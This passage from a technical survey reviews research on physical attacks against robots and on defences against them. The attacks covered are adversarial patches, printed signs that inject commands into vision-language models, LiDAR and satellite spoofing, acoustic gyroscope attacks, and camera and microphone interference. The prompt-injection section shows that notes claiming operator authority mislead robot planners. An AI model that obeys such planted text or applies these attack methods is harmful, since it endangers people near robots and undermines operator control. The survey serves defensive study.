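An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a computer has adjusted, in many small steps, until a neural network makes a mistake when the pattern is in view. The network may miss an object, report one that is not there, or choose the wrong movement. A patch need not resemble any object, unlike a poster of a cart, which misleads a robot because it looks like a cart. Texture attacks adjust the whole surface of an object in the same way.

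### How attackers design a patch

A pattern that works in only one photograph is of little use against a moving robot, because the next camera image shows it at a different size and angle. Attackers therefore test each version of the pattern in many scenes and views, and keep the changes that increase the average error. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write this goal as

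δ* = arg max E[J(π(P(x, δ, T)))]

Here δ is the pattern, x is a camera image, and T is a random change in the patch's position or angle. P adds the patch to the image, π is the robot's policy, J measures how badly the policy performs, and E averages over many images and changes. The search is limited to patterns below a set size. Because the score is an average, a pattern that works in 60% of all views ranks above one that always works from straight ahead but fails in the other 90% of views.

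How the attacker searches depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. In a black-box attack, they see only the model's outputs. They can try many variations and keep the best, or design the patch on a similar model they have and hope it also works on the target.

Even a black-box attack can require a lot of access. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used only the movements that a policy chose, but its standard procedure needed 204,800 queries per patch, which would take 57 hours at one query per second. An attacker could run that many queries on a copy of the robot's software, but not by watching a delivery robot in a corridor.

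### Hiding an object from a searching robot

The most direct navigation evidence comes from Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*. They put partly transparent patches on objects in Habitat, a simulator of real homes, and sent a robot to find those objects. The attack was white-box and targeted the robot's object detector. The robot's average success rate over six kinds of object fell from 94.9% to 72.5%. The rate fell from 100% to 60% for televisions and did not change for beds, although the robot took less efficient routes to the beds.

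The results for single objects are uncertain. The paper describes 100 searches per object, but it gives a normal success rate of 93.75% for plants, which is impossible with 100 searches and would fit 15 successes out of 16.

Chen and colleagues also tested the detector from different viewpoints. It missed the television in 19% of views without a patch and 30% with a random pattern. A pattern designed from one viewpoint raised the miss rate to 74%, and one designed from 20 viewpoints raised it to 89%. Adjusting the transparency as well raised it to 98%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of views out of 121, but the paper describes a test on 100 new views, so the 121 may include views used in the design.

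The robot still found the television in 60% of searches, even though the detector missed it in almost every test view. The robot has many chances to detect an object during a search. The patch also looked different in the navigation test, because Habitat cannot display partly transparent materials. Chen and colleagues did not test a printed patch.

A patch like this on the red cart would affect only the hospital robot's camera detector. The LiDAR would still measure the cart and the costmap would still mark it as an obstacle, so the robot might steer around the cart and keep looking for it.

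### Disturbing every camera image

Li and Jiang (2026), in *AdvNav*, attacked agents that follow written directions through a building. They covered every camera image with a smooth pattern resembling haze or dust on the lens, rather than adding a patch. The attack was black-box, but the attacker could see the probability the agent gave to each possible move. The attack tried up to 200 patterns for each set of directions.

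The tests ran two agents in Matterport3D, a simulator built from scans of real buildings. HAMT is a network trained for this task, and MapGPT uses a general vision-language model to choose each move. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of routes that an agent completed without the disturbance but failed with it. The attacker also tuned the three simpler disturbances.

| Disturbance | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
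|---|---|---|---|
| Changed brightness | 7.7% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| Black block over part of the image | 38.7% | 17.8% | 27.4% |
| Random noise | 19.1% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| AdvNav's pattern | 49.7% | 66.0% | 87.3% |

A second measure, which scores successes lower when the route is long, fell from 57.7% to 29.4% for HAMT. MapGPT's score on this measure fell from 61.1% to 18.0% with Qwen3-VL and from 39.9% to 4.7% with GPT-4V.

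Random noise alone caused most of the drop in MapGPT's performance, and AdvNav's pattern added only 7 to 10 percentage points. MapGPT therefore seems to have trouble with poor images in general. Some of its failures may also be due to chance, because language models can give different answers to the same input and the attack had up to 200 attempts per route.

To do this to a real robot, an attacker would have to run the same route many times first, then alter the camera's signal or cover its lens. Li and Jiang worked only in simulation.

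### How errors build up and how a robot recovers

The agents in those tests repeatedly choose between neighbouring positions. After one wrong choice, the agent is in a place the directions do not describe, so the next choice is harder. HAMT also bases each choice on its earlier images and moves, so a disturbed image can affect later decisions.

A small loss of accuracy at each step can therefore cause a large loss over a route. If the chance of a correct choice falls from 95% to 85%, the chance of six correct choices in a row falls from 74% to 38%. If the robot notices half of its wrong turns and goes back, the 38% rises to 63%.

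New views can also defeat a patch that hides an object. If the patch works in 90% of views and the views are independent, the robot has an 88% chance of detecting the object at least once in 20 views. In practice the chance is lower, because successive images are similar and the attacker has chosen a pattern that works from many angles.

The robot's rules for accepting a detection also matter. In the same example, requiring two detections in a row, as James and colleagues' search system does, would reduce the robot's chance of accepting the hidden object from 88% to 16%. A better rule might have the robot approach and look again after a single detection, and require more evidence only before announcing arrival.

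### Patches against robot arms

Much of the newer research concerns vision-language-action models that control robot arms. Many of these studies use LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks in four groups. Their results are about manipulation rather than navigation, but they show which errors carry over from one model to another.

Lu and colleagues used OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, to design a patch, then tested it on other policies without using any information from them. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, did the same with FastWAM, a world action model. The table gives the average share of LIBERO tasks that each policy completed. OpenVLA-oft is a retrained version of OpenVLA, and OpenVLA-oft-w is a variant trained on all four task groups.

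| Model used for the design | Policy tested | No patch | Random pattern | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.3% | – | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-oft | 97.0% | – | 43.5% |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 92.0% | – | 86.0% |
| FastWAM | LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| FastWAM | Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| FastWAM | OpenVLA-oft | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| FastWAM | π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

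The OpenVLA patch worked well on close relatives of OpenVLA but had little effect on π0, which has a different design and training data. The patch transferred between relatives partly because models can represent images in similar ways. Lu and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in a target model's image features from those of the model used to design the patch.

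The FastWAM patch had a much larger effect on π0, so a different design is not a reliable defence. A random pattern lowered π0's success by 17 points and the designed one by a further 50, so part of the drop came from having any unfamiliar pattern on the table. Position also mattered. When Liu and colleagues moved their patches to three other places on the table, away from the objects in the task, the five policies succeeded in 50% to 91% of attempts.

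The attack success rates in Han and colleagues' study also include ordinary failures. OpenVLA failed 86.0% of attempts with their black-box patches, which look like natural pictures. It failed 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place and 23.5% with nothing there.

Tests on real arms vary in how physical they are:

- *Printed patch, measured success.* In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch cut an arm's success from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in another.
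- *Printed patch, demonstration.* Han and colleagues show an arm that stops when a printed patch comes into view and resumes when someone removes it. They do not give a success rate for this test.
- *Real arm, digital patch.* *PASA-KV* (2026) used a real arm but added the patch to the camera image by software, so the test leaves out printing, lighting and viewing angle.
- *Real training data, simulated test.* The results that Lu and colleagues call "physical" in their tables come from patches designed with data from real robots and tested in LIBERO.

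These patches would probably be less effective against a mobile robot that sees them from a distance. In Han and colleagues' white-box tests on OpenVLA, patches covering 1% of the image or less had only a modest effect, but patches covering 2% caused 77% of attempts to fail. With a focal length of 600 pixels and a 640 by 480 pixel image, a 25 cm patch covers 0.3% of the image at 5 m, 1% at about 2.7 m and 2% at about 1.9 m. A robot arm's camera may be close to the patch throughout a task, while a passing robot may see it at that size for only a few seconds. Other policies may have different thresholds.

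### Signs that a robot reads as commands

A robot controlled by a vision-language model can also read text in its surroundings, and *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that visible text has a disproportionate influence on such models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. A robot is more exposed than an image classifier because it may treat the text as an instruction.

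*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with signs in ordinary language. Its software chose the wording and appearance of each sign using only the target model's answers. The tasks were to choose a safe roof for a drone to land on, decide a car's next movement, find a particular police car from a drone, and control a small robot vehicle with another vehicle in its way. The table shows the share of images for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the software had not used these images to design the signs.

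| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot vehicle, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so the signs account for only some of its errors. In one robot-vehicle example, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but took the sign to mean it was safe to go.

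The robot-vehicle test used printed signs and the vehicle's own camera, but it scored the model's answers to photographs rather than counting collisions. The test that came closest to a complete task was a simulated drone flight. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the roof with debris in 92% of runs when a sign labeled that roof safe.

The police-car task is the most relevant to the hospital robot. The attacker put a false police label on a civilian car, and the model accepted the car as the target. A false label could likewise make the robot accept the wrong cart, and the checks for flat pictures would not help because the cart is real.

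Signs can also delay a robot's decisions without giving it a command. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns text that makes a model reason for longer than necessary. If this delays an answer by two seconds, a robot that keeps driving at 1 m/s travels another 2 m.

### Defences against patches

Simple image filters do little to stop adversarial patch attacks. In simulated tests reported in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, compressing or blurring the images left the attack success rate at 69% or higher.

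Adversarial training adds patched images to the training data and rewards the model for responding correctly. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies it to OpenVLA's image encoder, the part that converts camera images into features for the rest of the model. Before this training, OpenVLA had almost no resistance to patches. Retraining a whole policy is much harder. Lu and colleagues warn that it needs huge amounts of robot data and computing power, and can substantially reduce normal performance. In the navigation tests described earlier, training with sensor faults sometimes reduced normal performance too. Li and Jiang suggest adversarial training for navigation agents but did not test it.

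Another approach is to find the patch and remove it from the image. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) describes several such methods, most of them developed for image recognition rather than for robots. Any detector that looks for noisy patterns has trouble with natural-looking patches like those of Han and colleagues.

Certified defences work without locating the patch. Wang and colleagues describe a network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. As a simplified example, suppose 100 parts of the image each vote for a label and a patch can affect at most 12 of them. Changing 12 votes from "cart" to "bed" reduces the cart's lead by 24, so a lead of more than 24 votes is safe whatever pattern the patch carries. The guarantee assumes a maximum patch size in the image, so it no longer holds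 if the robot drives close enough for the patch to exceed that size. It also does not cover a disturbance like AdvNav's, which affects every pixel.

The defence with the best measured result compares what the camera shows with the robot's joint-position readings and intervenes when they disagree (*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, 2026). Under an attack called VLA-Hijack, it raised OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO from 2% to 62%. Without an attack, the rate was 68% with or without the defence.

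This defence is particularly well suited to VLA-Hijack, which targets the policy's visual perception of the robot's own body. The attack also predates the defence, so the test does not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker could search for a pattern that causes errors while keeping the camera image consistent with the joint readings.

A wheeled robot could check for a patch that hides a cart by looking for places where its LiDAR detects something the size of a cart but the camera's detector reports nothing. It could then look again from another side, where the patch may be out of view. Comparing the motion in its camera images with its wheel and gyroscope readings would be less useful, because the patch would not affect that comparison.

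Adding a second camera is not enough to protect a robot if both cameras can see the patch. Liu and colleagues designed their patches using images from a fixed camera and a wrist-mounted camera, so the pattern had to work in both views.

### Treating text as information

Defences against written commands are better measured. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes in a real workspace and asked three models to plan a fruit-sorting task from photographs. They tested 20 misleading notes and three defences. The table gives the share of trials in which the note misled the model as intended.

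| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the model to check its plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text before the model receives the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A neutral note and notes that looked like ordinary labels never caused an error. Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system succeeded most often. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation, so it had read the text and given it too much authority.

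The averages understate the risk from an attacker who can choose the wording. When the operator's command stated the full sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two of the 20 notes every time, even when told to ignore text. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test wording optimized against the defences and leave that to future work. All three models are older than the current generation, so newer ones may behave differently.

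None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit. But covering text would be a serious problem in a hospital, where a robot may need to read room numbers, cart labels and wet-floor warnings. A more practical rule is to let signs inform the robot without letting them change its task. A sign could help it find a room or make it slow down, but could not give it a new destination or cancel a stop for an obstacle. The robot could also check cart labels against a second source, such as the hospital's equipment records. Someone could still block the robot with a false "no entry" sign, so it should ask staff for help if a sign conflicts with its map or instructions.

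## Laser, radio and sound signals aimed at the sensors

An attacker can make a sensor's reading wrong by sending a signal into the sensor. A patch or a misleading sign instead causes software to misinterpret an accurate camera image.

LiDARs, ultrasonic rangers and satellite receivers each detect a particular kind of signal, which an attacker can imitate. Other sensors respond to signals they were not designed to measure. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* that sound can shake the moving parts of a gyroscope and that the wires in a sensor can act as antennas. The intended kind of signal also causes errors if it is too strong, as when a bright light saturates a camera.

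The last column of the table gives the most realistic robot test among the studies discussed below.

| Sensor | Outside signal | False reading | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Laser pulses | False walls, or real ones missing | Ground vehicle outdoors |
| Satellite receiver | Counterfeit radio signals | A plausible but wrong position | Aircraft in flight (slow, hidden drift only in simulation) |
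| Gyroscope | Sound | A rotation that is not happening | Commercial drone in flight |
| Camera | Light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound | Blank, striped, cut or blurred images | Robot arm in a laboratory |
| Microphone | Ultrasound or laser light | Noise or a false command | Robot arm in a laboratory |

### False pulses in a LiDAR scan

If a LiDAR detects a pulse from another laser and treats it as an echo of its own pulse, it places a point at the distance that matches the arrival time. With enough of these pulses, an attacker can create a false wall. In a removal attack, the extra pulses mask the real echoes, so the scan shows scattered noise where there is a wall or a person. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which either kind of attack altered nearly all the points across about 80° of a LiDAR's horizontal view.

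A false wall can make the hospital robot stop or take a detour, and removing the points of a real bed can make it drive into the bed. Both attacks can also corrupt the robot's position estimate.

Newer LiDARs use the varied timing and pulse fingerprints described earlier to resist injected pulses, but Nagata and colleagues bypassed fingerprinting with a moving mirror.

### Why scan matching follows false points that agree

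In a simplified version of scan matching, each point i lies on a surface that faces in direction nᵢ, and rᵢ is the movement in that direction that the point implies. The software chooses the movement t that minimises

Σ(nᵢ·t − rᵢ)²

A point on a side wall of a corridor shows how far the robot has moved sideways, but not how far it has moved along the corridor. Suppose a scan contains 300 points on the side walls and 20 on a door at the far end. Only the 20 door points measure movement along the corridor. If the robot moves 10 cm toward the door between scans, all 20 give a distance of 10 cm, and the estimate is correct.

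Now suppose an attacker adds 40 false points that form a wall across the corridor, always 5 m ahead of the robot. A wall that never gets closer implies that the robot is standing still. The estimate becomes the average of all 60 points:

(20 × 10 + 40 × 0)/60 = 3.3 cm

After 100 scans the robot has driven 10 m, but its estimated position has advanced only 3.3 m. The 300 points on the side walls do not help, since they contain no information about forward movement.

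The false points do this damage only because they imply the same motion. If half of them implied 30 cm forwards and the other half 10 cm backwards, they would average 10 cm forwards and leave the estimate correct. Random noise tends to cancel out in the same way, so scan matching normally copes well with it.

A false wall that moves can do more harm than one at a fixed distance. If it retreats by 20 cm per scan, the same calculation gives −10 cm, and the robot seems to be driving backwards. Most programs discard pairs of points that are too far apart to be the same object, so a wall that jumps several metres between scans has little effect, but one that moves smoothly gets past this filter. Tightening the filter limits the error in each scan but can discard correct matches when the robot turns quickly.

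### SLAMSpoof on a ground vehicle

Nagata and colleagues used this reasoning in 2025 to predict where a LiDAR's position estimate is most vulnerable. They calculated how strongly the points in a scan fix the robot's position in each direction, using the matrix

H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ

where Jᵢ describes how the mismatch at point i changes when the robot's estimated position or heading changes. In the simplified corridor, this gives a strength of 300 across the corridor and 20 along it. A place is vulnerable if the points that fix the weakest direction are all in one part of the view, where a single attacker can alter them. Open areas with one building tend to be vulnerable, while streets with buildings on all sides are much less so.

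In simulation, the average error was much larger at places chosen by the method than at random places. It was 11.0 m compared with 0.7 m for false points, and 14.1 m compared with 1.1 m for removed points.

The researchers then tested both attacks outdoors on a ground vehicle. Three programs estimated its position from the LiDAR alone. The table gives the position errors.

| Program | Points removed | False points added |
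|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The removal attack caused errors of more than 4.2 m in all three programs. In separate simulations, false points had done more damage than removal at the most vulnerable places for two of the three programs. The researchers suggest that false points did less damage in the physical test because the equipment could add them to only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 scan lines. The team had limited the LiDAR's range to 50 m so that some parts of the course would be more vulnerable than others. At full range, the sensor might have detected objects farther away for the programs to match.

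The program most similar to the hospital robot's is hdl_localization, which compares each scan with a stored map. It had the smallest errors, but an error of 2.8 m is still enough to put the robot in the wrong room. As with mirrors, the hospital robot's wheel encoders would probably reduce the error. Nagata and colleagues suggested adding an IMU as one possible defence.

### D-SLAMSpoof indoors

A year later, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, showed that an IMU is not enough by itself, and that places with plenty of walls and corners are not safe either. The false points now formed flat or corner-shaped walls instead of a curved one, which pulled the estimate in a more consistent direction. The false walls also moved towards or away from the LiDAR.

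In simulation, the researchers placed the attacker at 100 positions along each of three recorded campus routes. They counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 m. The older attack, which used a curved wall that stayed at a constant distance, succeeded in 22.8% of cases on average, and the new one in 87.2%.

The physical test took place indoors with a LiDAR and an IMU on a rig built to resemble a mobile robot. The attack's success rate was nearly 100% against the three programs from the moving-mirror tests (KISS-ICP, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM), including the two that also use the IMU.

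That figure comes from running each program 100 times on each recording, with different random starting values. The programs fail reliably on the recorded attacks, but the figure does not measure how often an attacker would succeed in 100 separate attempts. The rig also did not use the false estimate to steer itself, so the test does not show what a robot would have done.

The attack also requires the attacker to know the LiDAR's scan pattern. Nagata and colleagues expect it to work less well on newer LiDARs with varied pulse timing or fingerprints, and recommend such sensors as a defence. A hospital that keeps its robots for many years may still have older LiDARs.

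### ISD-SLAM: switching to dead reckoning

The same paper introduces a defence called ISD-SLAM, which uses the fact that laser pulses cannot alter an IMU or wheel encoder. It works in four steps:

1. Compare the movement estimated from the LiDAR with the movement from dead reckoning. The software calculates one error for direction and one for speed, and combines them into a score, D = w₁·E_direction + w₂·E_speed. If D exceeds a threshold, it assumes an attack.
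2. Discard the LiDAR's position estimate and continue by dead reckoning.
3. When the attack ends, restart the SLAM program to clear the accumulated error.
4. Join the new path to the old one, so that the robot's position still refers to the same starting point.

In the corridor example, the wheels would give a speed of 1 m/s, while scan matching would give 0.33 m/s. A gap this large is easy to detect, but the usual way of combining sensors would merge the two speeds, so the false one would still affect the result.

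In simulated attacks on two routes not used for tuning, the method detected 97% of the attacks' effects, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It also prevented the large, sudden position errors that occurred without it. Nobody has reported a physical test of the defence. The researchers note that the weights w₁ and w₂ are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

In the fourth step, the researchers calculated how far the robot moved between the alarm and the restart by assuming a constant velocity, which can be inaccurate for a robot that often stops. If a robot travelling at 1 m/s stops halfway through a ten-second attack, this assumption puts it 5 m too far along. A wheeled robot could use its measured wheel movement instead.

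Dead reckoning also drifts, which limits how long the robot can drive this way. The paper does not give a drift rate, so the times in the table are estimates based on figures from earlier sections. They show how long a robot moving at 1 m/s would take to build up an error of 25 cm, the whole tolerance of Nav2's default arrival test.

| Source of dead reckoning | Time to a 25 cm error |
|---|---|
| Accelerometers, with the tilt estimate off by 1° | 1.7 seconds |
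| Wheel encoders with a 1% mismatch, no gyroscope | 5 seconds |
| Wheel encoders and gyroscope, as in the 541-metre indoor test | 32 to 48 seconds |

The last row assumes that the error grew steadily over the 541 metres. Half a minute may be enough time to drive past a stationary attacker or stop somewhere out of the way, but not to finish a long delivery if the attack continues.

An attacker may also keep D below the threshold by pulling the LiDAR estimate away slowly, just as slow drift passes the innovation test. Even if ISD-SLAM gets the position right, the laser scan still contains the false walls and may be missing real obstacles. The robot needs another obstacle sensor to keep driving safely, and without one it should stop.

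### Counterfeit satellite signals

Outdoor robots face similar attacks on satellite positioning. A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. A delay of 10 nanoseconds makes a satellite seem 3 m farther away. The real signals are weak, and most civilian ones carry no proof of who sent them, so a receiver may lock on to stronger counterfeit signals. Park and Yoo (2026) note in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* that researchers have taken control of an aircraft this way in the field.

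Jamming makes the receiver lose its position, but spoofing may go unnoticed, especially if the false position starts at the true one and gradually moves away.

In *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, Panda (2026) searched for spoofing patterns that cause as much damage as possible without triggering the position estimator's alarm. In simulation, a drone with a learned navigation policy had to reach a goal while avoiding other aircraft. Without spoofing, it succeeded in about 98% of flights and collided in 2%. With the undetected spoofing, it succeeded in 28% to 29% and collided in 70% to 72%.

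Detectors that worked very well against simpler attacks missed most hidden spoofing. A learned detector that monitored whole flights raised an alarm in nearly all flights with the simpler attacks, but in only 10% to 15% of those with hidden spoofing. Panda also scored detection on short stretches of flight, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell from nearly 1 for the simpler attacks to between 0.50 and 0.56 for hidden spoofing.

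The collision rate was so high partly because the drone's software locates the nearest aircraft by subtracting the drone's own estimated position from the aircraft's position. An error in that estimate misplaces the aircraft by the same amount. A pavement robot that detects people with its own LiDAR avoids this problem because it measures their distance directly, but it may still follow its map into the road if its estimated position is 2 m off to the side.

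### Checking satellite positions against something else

Drones that fly in a group can measure the distances between them and compare these with the distances calculated from their satellite positions. This exposes a drone whose position is wrong when the others are right. But if an attacker shifts every satellite position 5 m east, the calculated distances stay the same and the comparison can't detect the attack. Park and Yoo reproduced an earlier detector of this kind, and it flagged a slow shared shift only 1.7% of the time, less than its 5% false-alarm rate.

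The autopilot's own alarm stayed silent, but a separate monitor on each drone detected the attack in all 20 simulated runs at every drift speed tested, from 2 to 20 cm/s. It did so after the flight, by examining the whole sequence of Kalman-filter innovations. The monitor also raised a false alarm in one of ten normal runs, and it could not give the drones their true positions.

To recover their true positions, the drones need a reference that does not depend on satellites, such as a fixed radio beacon or a landmark that a camera can recognise. Only some of the drones need one, because the software reconstructs the shape of the group from the measured distances, then fits that shape to the drones that have a reference. In simulations where the satellite positions had drifted by about 10.1 m, this method located the other drones with a median error of 0.39 m.

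The reference must itself be stable. Suppose it can drift at up to γ cm/s. Over a flight of length T, the detector has to tolerate a difference of γT to avoid false alarms. If the reference also happens to drift in the same direction as the attack, it hides another γT. An attack that starts at time s and moves the position at speed v can therefore go undetected unless v(T − s) exceeds 2γT, or

v > 2γ/(1 − s/T)

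For an attack that starts a quarter of the way through the flight, this limit is about 2.7 times the drift of the reference. Measurement noise added about 1.3 cm/s to the limit in the simulations. With a reference that drifts at 1 cm/s, the drones could miss a shift of up to about 4 cm/s, which adds up to 12 m in five minutes. A fixed beacon with almost no drift would lower the limit to little more than the noise.

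A single vehicle can use its own motion sensors as the reference. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, compare the movement between successive satellite positions with the movement that onboard sensors measure. Their software divides the difference by its normal uncertainty and adds up any excess over time:

aₜ = max(0, ρ·aₜ₋₁ + qₜ)

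Here qₜ is the excess at the latest step and ρ is the share of the previous total that the software keeps. If the excess is 0.5 at every step and ρ is 0.9, the total climbs towards 5, ten times a single excess. After a brief error, the total shrinks again. A neural network then combines this total with the size of the latest difference and how quickly that difference is changing.

On one set of recordings from a car, the detector scored 0.993 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The method assumes the attacker cannot also alter the motion sensors. Wheel slip on a pavement robot would create a similar difference, so the software should check for a second sign of spoofing before it stops using satellite positions.

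Some indoor robots find their position from radio transmitters, which an attacker could imitate too. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) models a robot that calculates its distance d from each of three transmitters using the received signal strength, s/(1 + d²), where s is the transmitter's strength. If a transmitter 3 m away doubles its strength, the robot calculates a distance of 2 m.

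Changing one transmitter would normally give three distances that do not fit any single position, which the software could detect. If all three change consistently, the distances fit a false position. Medici and colleagues call this plausible but wrong estimate an illusion. In their model, the attacker uses it to lead the robot to a different place, where the robot concludes it has reached its goal. The attacker controls all three transmitters and always knows the robot's true position, so this is a theoretical worst case. A laser scan of the room would give the robot an independent check.

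### Sound that a gyroscope measures as rotation

Many gyroscopes contain a tiny vibrating mass that moves sideways when the sensor turns. Sound at the mass's natural frequency can make it move the same way when the sensor is still. The electronics take readings less often than the mass swings, so the fast vibration can look like a slow rotation, much as a spinning wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly.

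In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used this effect to make a drone follow the wrong target. The drone's camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the view steady. When the gyroscope reports a false rotation, the gimbal turns the camera to compensate. The tracking software relies on the target moving only a little between images. After an unexpected turn, another person may appear where the target should be, and the drone follows that person instead.

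The attack succeeded in 93.6% of simulated trials with two commercial gimbals and five tracking programs. The drone switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. In bench and flight tests with a commercial drone, the overall success rate was 95.5%.

These results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The main version of the attack places the sound source on the drone itself, which requires physical access. The attack also needs a second object of the same kind near the target, and Li and colleagues left crowded scenes for later work. In the research Xiao and colleagues reviewed, sound attacks on this kind of sensor reached at most 7.7 m, and the attacker had to know the sensor's natural frequency.

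A robot that follows a nurse through a hospital could make the same mistake if its camera is on a gimbal. If the camera is fixed, the false rotation would mainly affect the heading estimate. Shielding and better filters make the sensor less sensitive to sound, and comparing its readings with wheel encoders and laser scans, as described earlier, can catch much of the remaining error.

A legged robot has much less time than a wheeled one to respond to corrupted sensor data because it needs its motion sensors to stay upright. In the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) estimates that corrupted data can destabilise a four-legged robot in under 50 milliseconds, whereas a wheeled robot can tolerate it for more than half a second. Sabouri also rates most defences for robot perception as experimental, while protections for the radio link to the operator are already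 in use.

Sound can also affect ultrasonic rangers, which many robots carry to detect glass. The echo from a wall 2 m away returns after about 12 milliseconds. If another ultrasonic pulse arrives after 6 milliseconds, the sensor reports an obstacle at 1 m and the robot may stop unnecessarily. Continuous ultrasound can jam the sensor by hiding the real echo. The software should then treat the space ahead as unknown, so that it doesn't mistake the missing echo for an open corridor.

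### Interference with cameras and microphones

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, tested eight kinds of interference on robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Six affected the camera:

- Laser glare saturates the image sensor, so most of the scene disappears.
- Projected light adds a false pattern to the scene or the lens, like the projected images described earlier.
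- A flickering laser adds coloured stripes, because the camera records an image line by line.
- Electromagnetic interference in the camera's data cable corrupts some lines and turns bands of the image purple.
- Stronger corruption of the same data joins parts of different images together, so the picture looks cut.
- Ultrasound triggers the false camera-shake correction described earlier, which blurs the image.

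The other two affected the microphone that received spoken instructions. One masked the instruction with noise that people cannot hear. The other added an inaudible command to ignore the instruction and stay still.

The researchers first simulated all eight attacks, then carried them out on a real robot arm with two cameras in a laboratory. The arm had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts.

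| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser glare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Purple bands | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Cut image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise in the microphone | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False spoken command | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Almost every camera attack stopped the arm from completing its task. Some failures were also dangerous, with the arm dropping objects, hitting its surroundings or moving erratically. Even without an attack, OpenVLA succeeded in only half of its attempts, so its results are weaker evidence of the attacks' effects than those of the other models.

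Lu and colleagues conclude that their physical tests agree well with their simulations, but the results differ greatly for some attacks. π0 completed 77% to 98% of tasks, depending on the task group, under the strongest simulated light projection, but succeeded in only one of ten attempts under real projected light. The two tests used different tasks, and the researchers had adapted the models to the real arm with only an hour of recorded movements, which may have made the models less robust. Whatever the cause of the difference, good results in simulation do not show that a real robot would withstand these attacks.

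The microphone results depended on how much each model relied on the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, which follows instructions closely, acted on the false command every time, while π0 mostly ignored it. With the instruction drowned out, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in seven attempts, possibly because the arm had only one task to do. A hospital robot that may have to fetch any of several carts could not infer its task from the scene as easily.

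These attacks would be harder to carry out on a moving robot. A laser has to stay on the lens as the robot drives and turns. Many of the electromagnetic attacks that Xiao and colleagues reviewed had a demonstrated range of 10 cm or less, though a few worked from further away. The tests involved handling objects, so they do not measure how often a mobile robot would collide or reach the wrong place.

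As a defence, the researchers retrained the models on a mix of normal images and images with simulated interference. The next table shows OpenVLA's success at medium attack strength, averaged over the four groups of simulated tasks.

| Interference | Before retraining | After retraining |
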